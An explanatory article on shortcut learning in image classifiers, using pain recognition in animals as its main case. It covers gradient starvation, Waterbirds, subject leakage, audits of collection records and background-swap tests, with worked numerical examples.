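# Finding and removing shortcuts in image classifiers that judge pain and other safety-relevant conditions

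## What a shortcut is and why image classifiers learn one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list: pain or no pain, melanoma or harmless mole, drowsy or alert. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect labeled images, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's answers agree with the labels, so nobody writes down the rule that separates a face in pain from a calm one.

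The developers want the classifier to judge by the target feature, the visible sign of the condition itself, such as tightened eyelids in a face in pain. Training images usually contain other cues that predict the label. If most of the animals in pain sat in one kind of cage, the cage predicts the label too, perhaps better than the eyelids do. A shortcut is a cue other than the target feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. The background, the lighting, the camera and the colour of the skin can all be shortcuts.

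### From a horse to a definition

An older name for the problem is the Clever Hans effect. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered arithmetic and calendar questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of thirteen looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. People tense slightly as the taps approach the right number and relax when it arrives, and Hans was watching for that. Von Osten did not know he was giving the cue. Hans was usually right under ordinary conditions, so watching more ordinary performances would not have revealed that he relied on it.

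Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such cases under one name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, including real-world ones. They call the cue behind the rule a "shortcut feature", but people often call the cue a shortcut too.

Their toy experiment shows what counts as a shortcut under the definition and what doesn't. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. The researchers wanted it to use shape, but at least three rules fitted the training images equally well: the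 shape, the position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

The usual way of testing a classifier cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Developers split their images at random, train on one part and test on the other, so any shortcut in the first part is also in the second. An external test, which uses images from another site, camera or population, is more likely to reveal the difference. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token in the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

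### A worked example with two cages

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory has 500 images of animals in pain and 500 of animals not in pain. It photographed 95% of the animals in pain in a blue cage and 95% of the others in a white cage. A classifier trained on these images uses only the cage color, predicting pain when the cage is blue and no pain when it is white.

We can see what is wrong with the classifier by sorting the images into groups. Each group contains all the images that share one label and one value of the suspected shortcut.

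| Group | Images | Classifier's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, blue cage | 475 | Pain | 100% |
| Pain, white cage | 25 | No pain | 0% |
| No pain, white cage | 475 | No pain | 100% |
| No pain, blue cage | 25 | Pain | 0% |

The classifier is right on 95% of new images from the same laboratory. It scores 50% at a second laboratory, where cage colour is unrelated to pain, and 5% at a third, which uses the colours the other way round. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst, is 0% at all three.

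Suppose a second classifier uses the eyelids and is right 88% of the time in every group, so it scores 88% in all three laboratories. A developer who compares the two classifiers on images from the first laboratory will still choose the one that uses the cage, because it scores seven points higher there.

### Why training favours the shortcut

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels. At each step, the procedure uses the gradient to find the direction of change that lowers the loss fastest, then moves the weights slightly in that direction. The loss depends only on the answers, so a correct "pain" lowers it equally whether the classifier relied on the cage or the eyelids. The classifier can therefore learn any cue that separates the labels. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat covered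 in elephant skin, which standard networks of the time classified as an elephant.

When several cues predict the label, a classifier learns the easy ones first. A blue cage fills much of the picture and looks similar from one image to the next, while eyelid tension shows in only a few pixels, which shift whenever the head turns. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) links what a model learns early in training to the features that vary most across the raw images, which are often colour or background. Its test case is Coloured-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which red or green matches the label 90% of the time. The two directions along which those images differ most mainly represented colour.

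*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes how fast a network learns a shortcut. In the theory of very wide networks, the training error splits into components, and the i-th component shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλᵢt), where t is training time, η is the step size and λᵢ is the component's eigenvalue. A component with ten times the eigenvalue therefore shrinks ten times as fast. For linear networks on clustered data, Lim and colleagues prove that features of larger clusters get larger eigenvalues, and a shortcut that most images share creates large clusters. In an 18-layer network trained on real photographs, they found that the shortcut was easier to learn than the target feature, even though it matched the true label less well. This measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they identified the shortcut from the trained network's predictions.

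A classifier that learns the cage first often learns the eyelids late or not at all, because of the shape of the loss. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which for a choice between two labels is log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the score in favour of the correct label. It is positive when the classifier is right, and larger the more confident it is in that answer. Each image pulls on the weights with strength 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when m is zero, about 0.05 when m is 3, and under 0.01 when m is 5. Images that the classifier already gets right with confidence therefore have little effect on training. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how, once the shortcut fits the majority of images, the loss on them flattens out and little gradient remains to push the network towards the target feature.

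In the invented cage example, each of the 1,000 images starts with a pull of 0.5. The eyelids fit the label in every image, so the total pull towards learning them is 500. As the classifier relies more on the cage cue, the pull from each of the 950 matching images shrinks and the pull from each of the 50 exceptions grows. At a margin of about 2.9, the matching images' pull towards the cage cue (950 × 0.05 = 47.5) equals the exceptions' pull against it (50 × 0.95 = 47.5). Both groups still pull towards the eyelids, but the total has fallen from 500 to 95. If the cages had matched the labels 99% of the time, it would have fallen to about 20.

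That arithmetic follows an idealised case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), which also proves a fuller result for a small two-layer network. The target feature is whether two input values differ, and the shortcut is a third value. The network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and the shortcut then suppresses the target feature. If the share of exceptions is close enough to zero, the network ends up right on nearly all the matching examples and wrong on nearly all the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the target feature if there were no shortcut. Simulations with a fixed, larger share of exceptions gave a milder outcome, with some neurons learning the target feature later in training while others still carried the shortcut.

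*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved that, for two coupled features in a simplified network, strengthening the stronger one lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a small demonstration with points on a plane, they also showed that a slight shift that let one axis separate the two classes made the network ignore the other axis. Neither longer training nor the standard remedies for overfitting made the network use the second axis. They point out that starvation can help when the dominant feature still holds at test time, because the network then ignores weaker and noisier cues.

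Gradient starvation is probably not the whole explanation. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a penalty that stops margins from growing, which should keep the gradient from vanishing. But Lim and colleagues show that in a linear network, the larger clusters can dominate the decision even when such a penalty is strong. Under both accounts, the rare exceptions in the training set matter a great deal to someone building a classifier.

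Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, added coloured borders to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and varied how often the border colour matched the class. When they tested without borders, accuracy was 78.2% if the border had matched half the time, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95%, and 10.2% if it had always matched, which is about what guessing would give. The paper's theory contradicts itself in places, and most of the figures seem to come from single runs, but accuracy clearly fell as the border matched the class more often.

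*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts are spread through the whole network, so an engineer could not remove one by cutting out a single part. The early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, and the later layers mostly lost the target feature.

### Waterbirds, the standard laboratory case

To study shortcuts, researchers need images in which they already know the shortcut. They usually use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest. The smallest of the four combinations of bird and background, waterbirds on land, has 56 of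 the 4,795 training images. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so the combinations that are rare in training have enough images to measure accuracy reliably.

A classifier that used only the background would average 95% accuracy, with the groups weighted as in training, and score 0% in its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary 50-layer network, and after one pass through the training images it did nearly the same, averaging 93.8% and scoring 6.7% in its worst group. After 300 passes it labelled every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% on the test set, but it scored only 60.0% in its worst group. Much of what it learned from the rare training images did not carry over to new ones.

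Those results are from 2019 and came from a network that had already trained on other photographs. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained a network from scratch and got 88.8% on average and 32.2% in the worst group. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, so the gap between 60.0% and 32.2% doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training. The weakness was still present six years later, and researchers who propose ways to retrain classifiers, such as giving rare groups more weight, often report Waterbirds scores.

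Waterbirds is also kinder than practice. It has one planted shortcut with two values, and everyone knows what it is.

### Where a pain label comes from

Unlike a bird's species label, which records a fact, a pain label is an estimate, and how people make that estimate determines which shortcuts a classifier can learn. *Going Deeper than Tracking* (Broomé, Feighelstein and colleagues, 2022) reviews twenty studies on the automated recognition of pain and emotion in animals and describes how researchers obtain their labels.

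Many pain labels come from expert scoring, often with a grimace scale, on which trained people rate a few facial signs of pain, usually from 0 to 2 each. A sheep scale, for example, covers the ears, eyes and nose among other regions, and scores flat ears 0, rotated ears 1 and flipped ears 2. One automated system for sheep averages the scores for these three regions, so 2 for the ears, 1 for the eyes and 0 for the nose would give an overall score of 1. Expert scores keep the label close to the target feature, but they also carry any bias the raters have. Broomé and colleagues warn that good agreement between raters does not prove that the behaviour they agree on measures the inner state.

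Self-reports from adults are a common source of labels in research on human pain, but animals and newborn babies can't say how much something hurts.

In the remaining method, researchers record an animal before and after something painful and label the images by when they took them. In one study of cats, the pain images were taken 30 to 60 minutes after spaying surgery ended, before the cats got further painkillers. In studies of horses, researchers induced moderate, reversible pain with a blood-pressure cuff around a foreleg or chilli extract on the skin. The labels don't depend on a rater's opinion, and Broomé and colleagues say well-controlled versions of this method could reduce human bias and error.

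The drawback is that the label now records when the image was taken, and pain is only one of the things that changed between those times. A cat half an hour after surgery may also be groggy from the anaesthetic, have a shaved belly, and be photographed in a recovery cage in afternoon light. Each of these predicts the label as well as pain does. Stress is even harder to separate from pain because it also shows in the face. Horses in pain are also somewhat stressed, and a horse that is stressed but not in pain can look similar to one in acute pain.

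A missed case can leave a patient or an animal in untreated pain, let a melanoma keep growing, or leave a drowsy driver without a warning. False alarms lead to needless drugs and biopsies, and to drivers learning to ignore warnings. A shortcut concentrates these errors in particular groups. In the invented laboratory, all 25 of the animals in pain in white cages go untreated, even though the classifier's average accuracy is 95%.

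## Checking how the images and labels were collected

A developer can look for shortcuts before training a classifier. In the cage example, anyone with a list of which animal was in which cage could have seen that being in a blue cage was associated with pain. The first step is therefore to make a table with one row per image, recording the label and everything known about how the image and label were collected.

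| Record | How it could come to predict pain |
|---|---|
| Site and camera | A clinic supplies the pain images and a breeder the others |
| Date and time of day | Staff take baseline pictures in the morning and operate at noon |
| Cage or room | Animals recover in a separate room |
| Lighting | Staff dim the recovery room |
| Handler | One person works only on surgery days |
| Subject, and the video a frame came from | A few animals supply most of the pain images |
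| Traces of treatment | Wounds, stitches, ear marks, wet or shaved fur and implants appear only after the procedure |
| Person who gave the label | The strictest rater scored most of the images from after surgery |

Image files often store the date and camera model, and a short script can measure brightness. Someone has to look through the pictures to find traces of treatment. A missing entry should count as its own value, because gaps are rarely random. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* that many of the potential shortcuts a model could most easily detect in a set of intensive-care records were missing values.

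### How well the records alone predict the label

The next step is to measure how well each recorded detail predicts the label. In this invented example, a laboratory has noted the lighting in each of its 400 images.

| | Dim | Bright | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No pain | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The rule "dim means pain" is right for 180 + 140 = 320 of the 400 images, or 80%, without anyone looking at an animal. The phi coefficient expresses the same link as a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It multiplies the two counts that fit the rule, subtracts the product of the two that break it, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

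φ = (180 × 140 − 20 × 60) / √(200 × 200 × 240 × 160) ≈ 0.61

A phi of 0 means dim light is equally common in images with either label, and a phi of 1 means the lighting perfectly predicts the label. Phi is useful alongside accuracy because accuracy also depends on how common each label is. If 90% of the images showed no pain and the lighting were unrelated to the label, always answering "no pain" would be right 90% of the time, but phi would be 0.

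Suppose the laboratory now trains a pain classifier that scores 84% on new images with the same mix. That is 34 points better than coin-flipping but only four points better than the lighting rule. The classifier may still be judging by the eyelids, since the lighting rule's 80% shows only how well a classifier could do from lighting alone. The 80 images that break the rule help to show which cue it uses. A classifier that mostly follows the lighting could get all 320 ordinary images right and only 16 of the 80 exceptions. One that uses the eyelids, and does equally well in any light, would get about 67 of the exceptions right.

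Phi handles one yes-or-no record at a time. To use every record in the table together, the developer can fit a simple statistical model, such as a logistic regression or a small decision tree, to the records without the pixels, then test it on animals that were not used to fit it. Its score is the records-only baseline. In before-and-after surgery studies, the time record gives a perfect score by design.

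*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) compared models given the image, hospital records, or both, using about 23,600 hip X-rays. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture higher than a randomly chosen one without, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.78 for a model given only the image and 0.89 for one given only hospital records, such as the scanner used and whether the doctor had marked the order as urgent. Adding the image to those records made no measurable difference.

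They then built a test set in which the X-rays with and without fractures had similar patient and hospital records. On it, the image model's AUC fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. In the same check, another team's hip-fracture classifier kept an AUC of 0.99, although there were fewer records to match on. A strong records-only baseline is therefore a reason to test a classifier for shortcuts, though some classifiers will pass.

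Drenkow and colleagues added a second measurement in 2025, since a classifier can only use a record that leaves some trace in the image. The first measurement, which they call utility, is the mutual information between record and label, or how much knowing the record reduces uncertainty about the label. Utility needs no trained model, and it works for records with many values, such as dates. The lighting in the invented example would score about 0.3 on a scale where 1 means the record fully determines the label. To measure the second, detectability, they train a small network to predict the record from the image. Where the disease itself affects how the image looks, they do this separately for each label, so that the network can't work out the record by recognising the disease.

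They applied both to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images labelled malignant or benign. The year and the original height and width of the image ranked highest. The researchers had already resized every image to the same dimensions, so the remaining signal was probably a trace of the camera or clinic that a person would not notice. Skin colour had a utility of zero in this dataset, even though the network could partly detect it from the image.

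The year's utility was only 0.052. To test how much a link that weak could reduce a classifier's performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, varied how closely it matched the label in training, and reversed the match at test time. For a mark about as informative as the year, the AUC fell by roughly 0.2. That is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly visible and its meaning flipped completely, but it is a good reason not to dismiss a record merely because its link to the label is weak.

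### When the same animal is in both halves of the data

The subject column needs separate treatment because pictures of the same animal can end up in both the training and test sets. This problem, called subject leakage, can inflate the test score. Suppose the 200 pain images in the invented laboratory came from ten animals and the other 200 came from ten different animals, with 20 pictures of each. A random split that puts a fifth of the images in the test set leaves about 16 pictures of every animal in the training set. A classifier that memorises the twenty animals' coat patterns and their labels could then score 100% on the test but 50% on new animals.

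Photographing every animal both before and after surgery makes the coat useless as a cue, but it doesn't prevent leakage between the training and test sets. Frames from one video share the animal, the light, the angle of the head and nearly always the label, so if they are split across the two sets, a classifier can label the test frames correctly just by recognising the video.

Classifiers that memorise their training data normally do badly on the test, but subject leakage lets them do well because the test data are too similar to the training data, as *Practical guidelines for validation of supervised machine learning models* explains for sensors worn by animals. The size of the effect varies a great deal. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.892 for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings when one person's recordings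 could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.693 when they could not, with nothing else changed. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a similar change for leukaemia images lowered the AUC only from 0.920 to 0.880. The two models in that comparison used fixed image features. The researchers suspect that a network free to learn each patient's texture would lose more, but they did not test this.

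The problem also occurs with animal images. *Deep learning classification of reproductive tissue from ultrasound* describes an attempt to determine the sex of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from scans. Accuracy was inflated at first, and dropped to about 60% when the researchers split the scans by individual.

A suspiciously high score is one warning sign of data leakage. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, a network diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from brain recordings with 99.8% accuracy when segments from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. A review by Kapoor and Narayanan, cited in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), found some form of leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 fields.

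### The horse study

For *Pain assessment in horses using automatic facial expression recognition* (2021), Lencioni, de Sousa and colleagues filmed seven young horses at a feeder four times a day, for two days before castration and four days after it. They picked 3,000 frames from 320 videos. One trained observer cropped out the ears, the eyes, and the mouth and nostrils, and scored each crop on the Horse Grimace Scale. They trained one network for each region and a small network to combine the three. The combined system correctly classified 75.8% of 120 whole-face images when choosing among three levels of pain, and 88.3% when choosing between pain and no pain.

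These figures should first be compared with the mix of labels. Of the 120 images, 80 showed pain, so a program that always answered "pain" would have scored 66.7%. The ear network had the highest score of the three, 90.3%, but about 84% of its images showed no pain, and it recognised only 5 of the 18 test images with obvious pain.

A bigger problem is that Lencioni and colleagues assigned images to training and testing at random. They had an average of more than 400 frames per horse and about nine per video, so most test crops were probably closely related to crops in the training set. They also drew the 120 whole-face images at random from the original frames, and do not mention excluding frames whose crops had been used to train the three networks.

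In 2022, Broomé and colleagues, including Lencioni, compared nine classifiers of animal pain and listed Lencioni's among the four that did not use separate animals for training and testing. Feighelstein, Riccie-Bonot and colleagues (2024), in *Automated recognition of emotional states of horses from facial expressions*, objected that the study did not use leave-one-animal-out validation, which they call the gold standard, and suggested that doing so might have lowered the result. Neither group reran the classifier with the horses separated, so their criticism does not establish how much of the 88.3% is inflation. A different horse classifier in the 2022 comparison scored 75.4% with the animals separated, but it used other horses, pain that researchers had induced, and videos of the whole body, any of which could explain the gap.

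The 88.3% figure measures how well the system recognised pain in pictures of seven horses it had probably already seen, so it is weak evidence of how well the system would do on a horse it hadn't seen.

### How to separate the subjects

In a subject-separated split, the developer assigns each animal to one set, such as training or test, and puts all of its images in that set. These include neighbouring video frames, crops, and any mirrored or brightened copies made for training. The same split applies to each earlier stage of the system, such as a network that finds the face, because that network can also learn what a particular animal looks like.

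Most projects need three sets of animals. The network learns from the training animals. The developer uses the validation animals to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and sets aside the test animals until the end. If the developer uses the test animals to choose the stopping point, the test score is no longer independent.

With few animals, the result of a single split depends too much on which animals are in the test set. Leave-one-animal-out testing avoids this by training the classifier once for each animal, on all the others, and testing it on the one left out. Feighelstein and colleagues did this with 30 horses, training on 29 each time. When settings also need tuning, Broomé and colleagues recommend a second loop inside the first, so that tuning never uses the left-out animal. For neural networks, they also advise repeating the training from several random starting points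 and reporting the average result.

Each round may then have very few test images of one label, which makes the round's AUC unstable. The researchers in the Parkinson's study had this problem in rounds with only one or two healthy people, so they also calculated a single AUC from the pooled predictions of all rounds. Reporting each animal's score is also sensible, because a good average over seven horses can hide one horse on which the classifier fails.

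Using different animals for training and testing does not rule out a lighting shortcut. If staff photograph every new animal in pain in the same dim room, a classifier that labels dim images as pain will do just as well on animals that were not in the training set. To check for this shortcut, the developer needs to test on an external dataset, or at least on images from a room left out of training.

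### Deciding which cues are legitimate

Some records in the table are clearly not signs of pain, but many visible cues are harder to classify. A mouse with a hunched back or a pale nose may be in pain, still affected by the anaesthetic, or both. Drenkow and colleagues point out that a classifier should use a cue with high utility and high detectability if the cue has a real causal connection to the condition. No statistic can show whether it does, so someone who knows the condition has to decide.

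The signs on a grimace scale can have causes other than pain. NC3Rs, a British organisation that works to replace, reduce and refine animal experiments, tells laboratory staff in its *mouse grimace scale* guidance to score only awake animals and to watch each one briefly first, so that they don't score a passing expression. Researchers also use the scale to measure stress. In *A novel application tunnel in combination with medical training reduces stress*, they scored mice straight after procedures such as drawing blood from the tail. In *GrimACE*, Sturman, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) noticed that ear scores stayed high after operations on the skull, and they suspect that the surgery itself may have moved the ears.

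A developer could record the decisions like this. The rulings are examples and would differ between projects.

| Cue | For | Against | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened eyelids | On the grimace scale | Also seen in sleepy or stressed animals | Allowed in awake animals |
| Ear position | On the grimace scale | Head surgery may move the ears | Allowed except after head surgery |
| Hunched back | Associated with pain | May come from the anaesthetic | Not allowed until a control group settles it |
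| Pale nose | Pain may reduce blood flow | Anaesthetic, blood loss or lighting | Not allowed until a control group settles it |
| Implant or stitches | None beyond showing that surgery took place | Remain after the pain has gone | Not allowed |

To test whether a hunched back is a sign of pain, the control group would be animals given the same anaesthetic and painkillers but no operation. If they hunch as much as the animals that had the operation, hunching is a sign of the drugs rather than of pain. Painkillers can also change how much an animal moves. Sturman and colleagues found that mice given the opioid buprenorphine moved around much more four hours after surgery than mice given only meloxicam, an anti-inflammatory drug. A classifier trained on movement could therefore learn which drug the animal had received.

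The rulings need a date and a reason, and developers have to make them before running the tests. A developer who already knows that the classifier relies on hunching has a strong incentive to decide that hunching is a sign of pain. The question of whether posture counts as a sign of pain does arise in practice, since posture has influenced a classifier trained on mouse images.

### Removing the variation at the source

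Checking the records reveals problems in existing images, but researchers who have yet to take their images can try to keep recording conditions the same. GrimACE, a recording box for mice built by Sturman and colleagues, is designed to help with this. The mouse sits in a small white-walled chamber that slides into a fixed position in front of the cameras. The front and lid look black but let infrared light through, so the cameras can record the mouse in the dark and the room's lighting hardly affects the picture. Software selects sharp frames in which the mouse faces the camera, crops them to the face and scores five features from 0 to 2.

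Sturman and colleagues argue that a fixed set-up matters most when researchers want to compare treatments. Different laboratories often supply the images for different treatments, so the set-up and the treatment vary together, and training on those images cannot separate them.

The scoring was validated on 31 male mice with a C57BL/6 background, the dark-furred strain that neuroscientists use most, after skull surgery to fit implants. For each mouse, the scoring network was retrained only on images of the other 30, and the face-finding stage was kept separate in the same way. The automatic scores correlated with a human expert's scores at 0.87. Eight more mice, which had no surgery, went into the box on the same schedule, and their scores stayed low throughout.

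All the operated mice had received painkillers, so the network was trained on few examples of severe pain, and it tended to score some features too low. Sturman and colleagues say it would need more training and validation for females and for severe pain, and more training data for strains that look different. Two trainees taught by an expert gave very different scores for the same pictures, so the network was trained only on the expert's scores, and its correlation of 0.87 measures agreement with that one person.

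The box also can't remove the visible effects of surgery on the mouse. Its makers did not restrict the network to particular parts of the face, and they acknowledge that implants, stitches, hair loss and wet fur can still affect the network's scores. These cues can also affect the labels. The raters did not know when each picture was taken, but if they saw an implant, they could tell that the picture was taken after the operation.

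One of their results suggests that the network did not rely heavily on the implant as a shortcut. In the second experiment, the automatic scores rose after surgery and returned to their starting level by 48 hours, although the implants were still in place. If the network had treated the implant as a sign of pain, the scores would have stayed high. Wet fur and fresh wounds are harder to rule out this way, because fur dries and wounds close over about the same period as the pain fades.

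The handler can also vary, and the box doesn't control for that. Pain scores were slightly higher in the first experiment, which a woman carried out, than in the second, which two men carried out. Sturman and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the experimenter's sex could explain the difference, but the second experiment also had a more experienced surgeon and a different implant. Because all three changed together, it's impossible to tell from their data which one mattered.

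## Testing the classifier on altered images

A table of records shows which shortcuts a classifier could have learned. An altered-image test shows whether it uses one of them. The developer hides, swaps or edits one thing in each test image, leaves the trained classifier as it is, and sees whether its answers change. Pfungst tested Hans in a similar way, by changing what he could see.

### Four tests

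The fourth test below uses inpainting, which fills a region with generated pixels that match their surroundings.

| Test | Result that suggests a shortcut | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the face and keep the background | Accuracy stays well above guessing | Whether the classifier uses the background when the face is visible |
| Keep only the face | Accuracy drops sharply | Whether the lost background or the odd-looking blank area caused the drop |
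| Put the face on a background from the same or the opposite class | Accuracy is lower on opposite-class backgrounds | Which part of the background matters, and whether the face itself carries a shortcut |
| Add or remove one cue by inpainting | The answers change with the cue | Everything about cues that nobody thought to edit |

The third test misses some shortcuts, such as wet fur. If a developer cuts out the head of a mouse and pastes it onto another background, the wet fur is still in the image, so a classifier that relies on it would pass.

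All four tests need images of animals that were not in the training set. The pasted backgrounds should come from those images too, because the classifier may have memorised the training backgrounds.

### What the background contains and what the classifier uses

A developer can test what a classifier uses by running it on altered images. People often confuse this with training a new classifier on images with the faces removed. The new classifier's score shows how much information about the label the backgrounds contain, but not whether the existing classifier uses that information. Similarly, the lighting rule's 80% score did not show that the pain classifier used the lighting.

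In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran both experiments on photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They sorted the photographs into nine classes, such as dog, insect and fish, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. They made background-only images by covering the box around each object with copies of a strip of the scene beside it. A network trained on these images classified 50% of new ones correctly, so the backgrounds contained a lot of information about the class.

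On the same background-only test images, a network trained on whole photographs scored 41%, and one trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds scored 15%, close to guessing. The networks had learned to use different amounts of the information in the backgrounds.

A background-only model that does no better than guessing at pain is reassuring, at least about cues that a network of that kind can find. A high score is a reason to test the existing pain classifier.

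### The background gap

Xiao and colleagues also introduced a measure of how much a classifier depends on the background:

background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random-class backgrounds

The background gap is a classifier's accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class, minus its accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. Both sets of images use cut-and-pasted objects, so rough edges and leftover traces of the old scene affect both scores about equally. One 50-layer network correctly classified 96.3% of the original photographs, 89.9% of those with a new background from the same class, and 75.6% of those with a background from a random class, so its background gap was 14.3 points. Subtracting the random-class score from the original score would give 20.7 points, but 6.4 of those points were already lost when the new background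 came from the right class.

In a harsher version, every object gets a background from a wrong class. The same network scored 71.2% on these images, a gap of 18.7 points. The choice of version matters more when there are only two labels. Half of the random backgrounds will then match the face's label, so accuracy on random backgrounds falls halfway between the other two scores, and the random-class gap is half the opposite-class gap. Anyone reporting a gap needs to say which version they used.

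For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues also found a background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because they searched many backgrounds for each object. They concluded that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. Editing damage probably accounts for part of that 35%, because the figure compares edited images with unedited ones, and the same network's accuracy fell 12 points even on same-class backgrounds.

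The networks in that study date from 2020, and the more accurate ones tended to have smaller gaps. Large general-purpose models have not solved the problem. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tested three on Waterbirds without training them for the task. CLIP, which matches images to text, classified 60.0% of images correctly overall and 31.5% in its worst group. SAM 3, which outlines objects named in a prompt, scored 64.1% and 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, scored 86.5% and 70.6%, a difference of about 16 points even though the prompt told it to ignore the background. These differences are not background gaps, because each group contains different birds and one kind may be harder to recognise.

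### A worked example with 200 images

The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory tests its pain classifier on 200 images, half of them showing pain, and then on three altered versions of the same images.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 88% |
| Face hidden | 71% |
| Same-class background | 87% |
| Opposite-class background | 66% |

Moving the faces to new backgrounds of the same class lowered accuracy by only one point, so the cutting and pasting did little harm. The opposite-class gap is 87 − 66 = 21 points, or 42 images. The background therefore changed the classifier's answer for at least 42 faces. The true number may be higher, because some answers could have changed from wrong to right.

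The classifier also uses the face, or something that stays with the face when the background is replaced. If it used only the background, its accuracy would fall from 87% on same-class backgrounds to 13% on opposite-class ones, because it would be judging the class of the pasted background. Its accuracy would be the same on both if it used only the face.

The score of 71% with the face hidden shows that the classifier can get information about pain from outside the face. But with the face hidden, the classifier may rely on cues that a visible face would have outweighed, so the score doesn't show that the background accounts for 71 of the original 88 points.

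The developer can also roughly forecast accuracy at a laboratory with similar backgrounds that are unrelated to pain. About half the images there would have a matching background, so accuracy would be about halfway between 87% and 66%, or 76.5%, which is lower than the original test score of 88%.

### Intervals that respect the animals

The usual 95% interval for the hidden-face score is 0.71 ± 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 200), or about 65% to 77%. This formula assumes that the 200 images are independent. If they come from 20 animals with ten images each, they almost certainly aren't, because a classifier that gets one image of an animal right tends to get the others right.

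A common correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per animal and ρ is the correlation between results for the same animal. With m = 10 and an invented ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 200 images provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. The interval widens to about 59% to 83%.

Resampling the animals avoids the need to estimate ρ. A program draws 20 animals at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and takes all the images of each animal drawn. It calculates the accuracy, repeats the draw a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the background gap, it keeps the same-class and opposite-class versions of each image together, so each draw compares the two versions on the same faces. With few animals, such as the seven in the horse study, the range can be misleadingly narrow.

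### Chest X-rays without the lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied the first two tests to 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest collection, labeled for five conditions, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye from the Chákṣu collection, labeled for glaucoma. In the X-rays, the region of interest was the lungs, which a program had outlined. In the eye photographs, it was the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, which doctors examine for glaucoma. Five experts had outlined the disc.

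The researchers made five versions of each collection:

- the whole image
- the region hidden with a contour mask
- the region hidden behind a box
- only the region, cut out along its contour
- only the region, cut out as a box

They trained a separate set of 121-layer networks on each version, then tested every set on all five versions. The experiment therefore examines both what information the images contain and what an ordinary classifier uses.

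The X-rays contained plenty of information outside the lungs. Networks trained and tested with the lungs boxed out had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 for all five versions when training and test images had the same mask. A baseline that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so the networks were using more information from the images than those three records contain.

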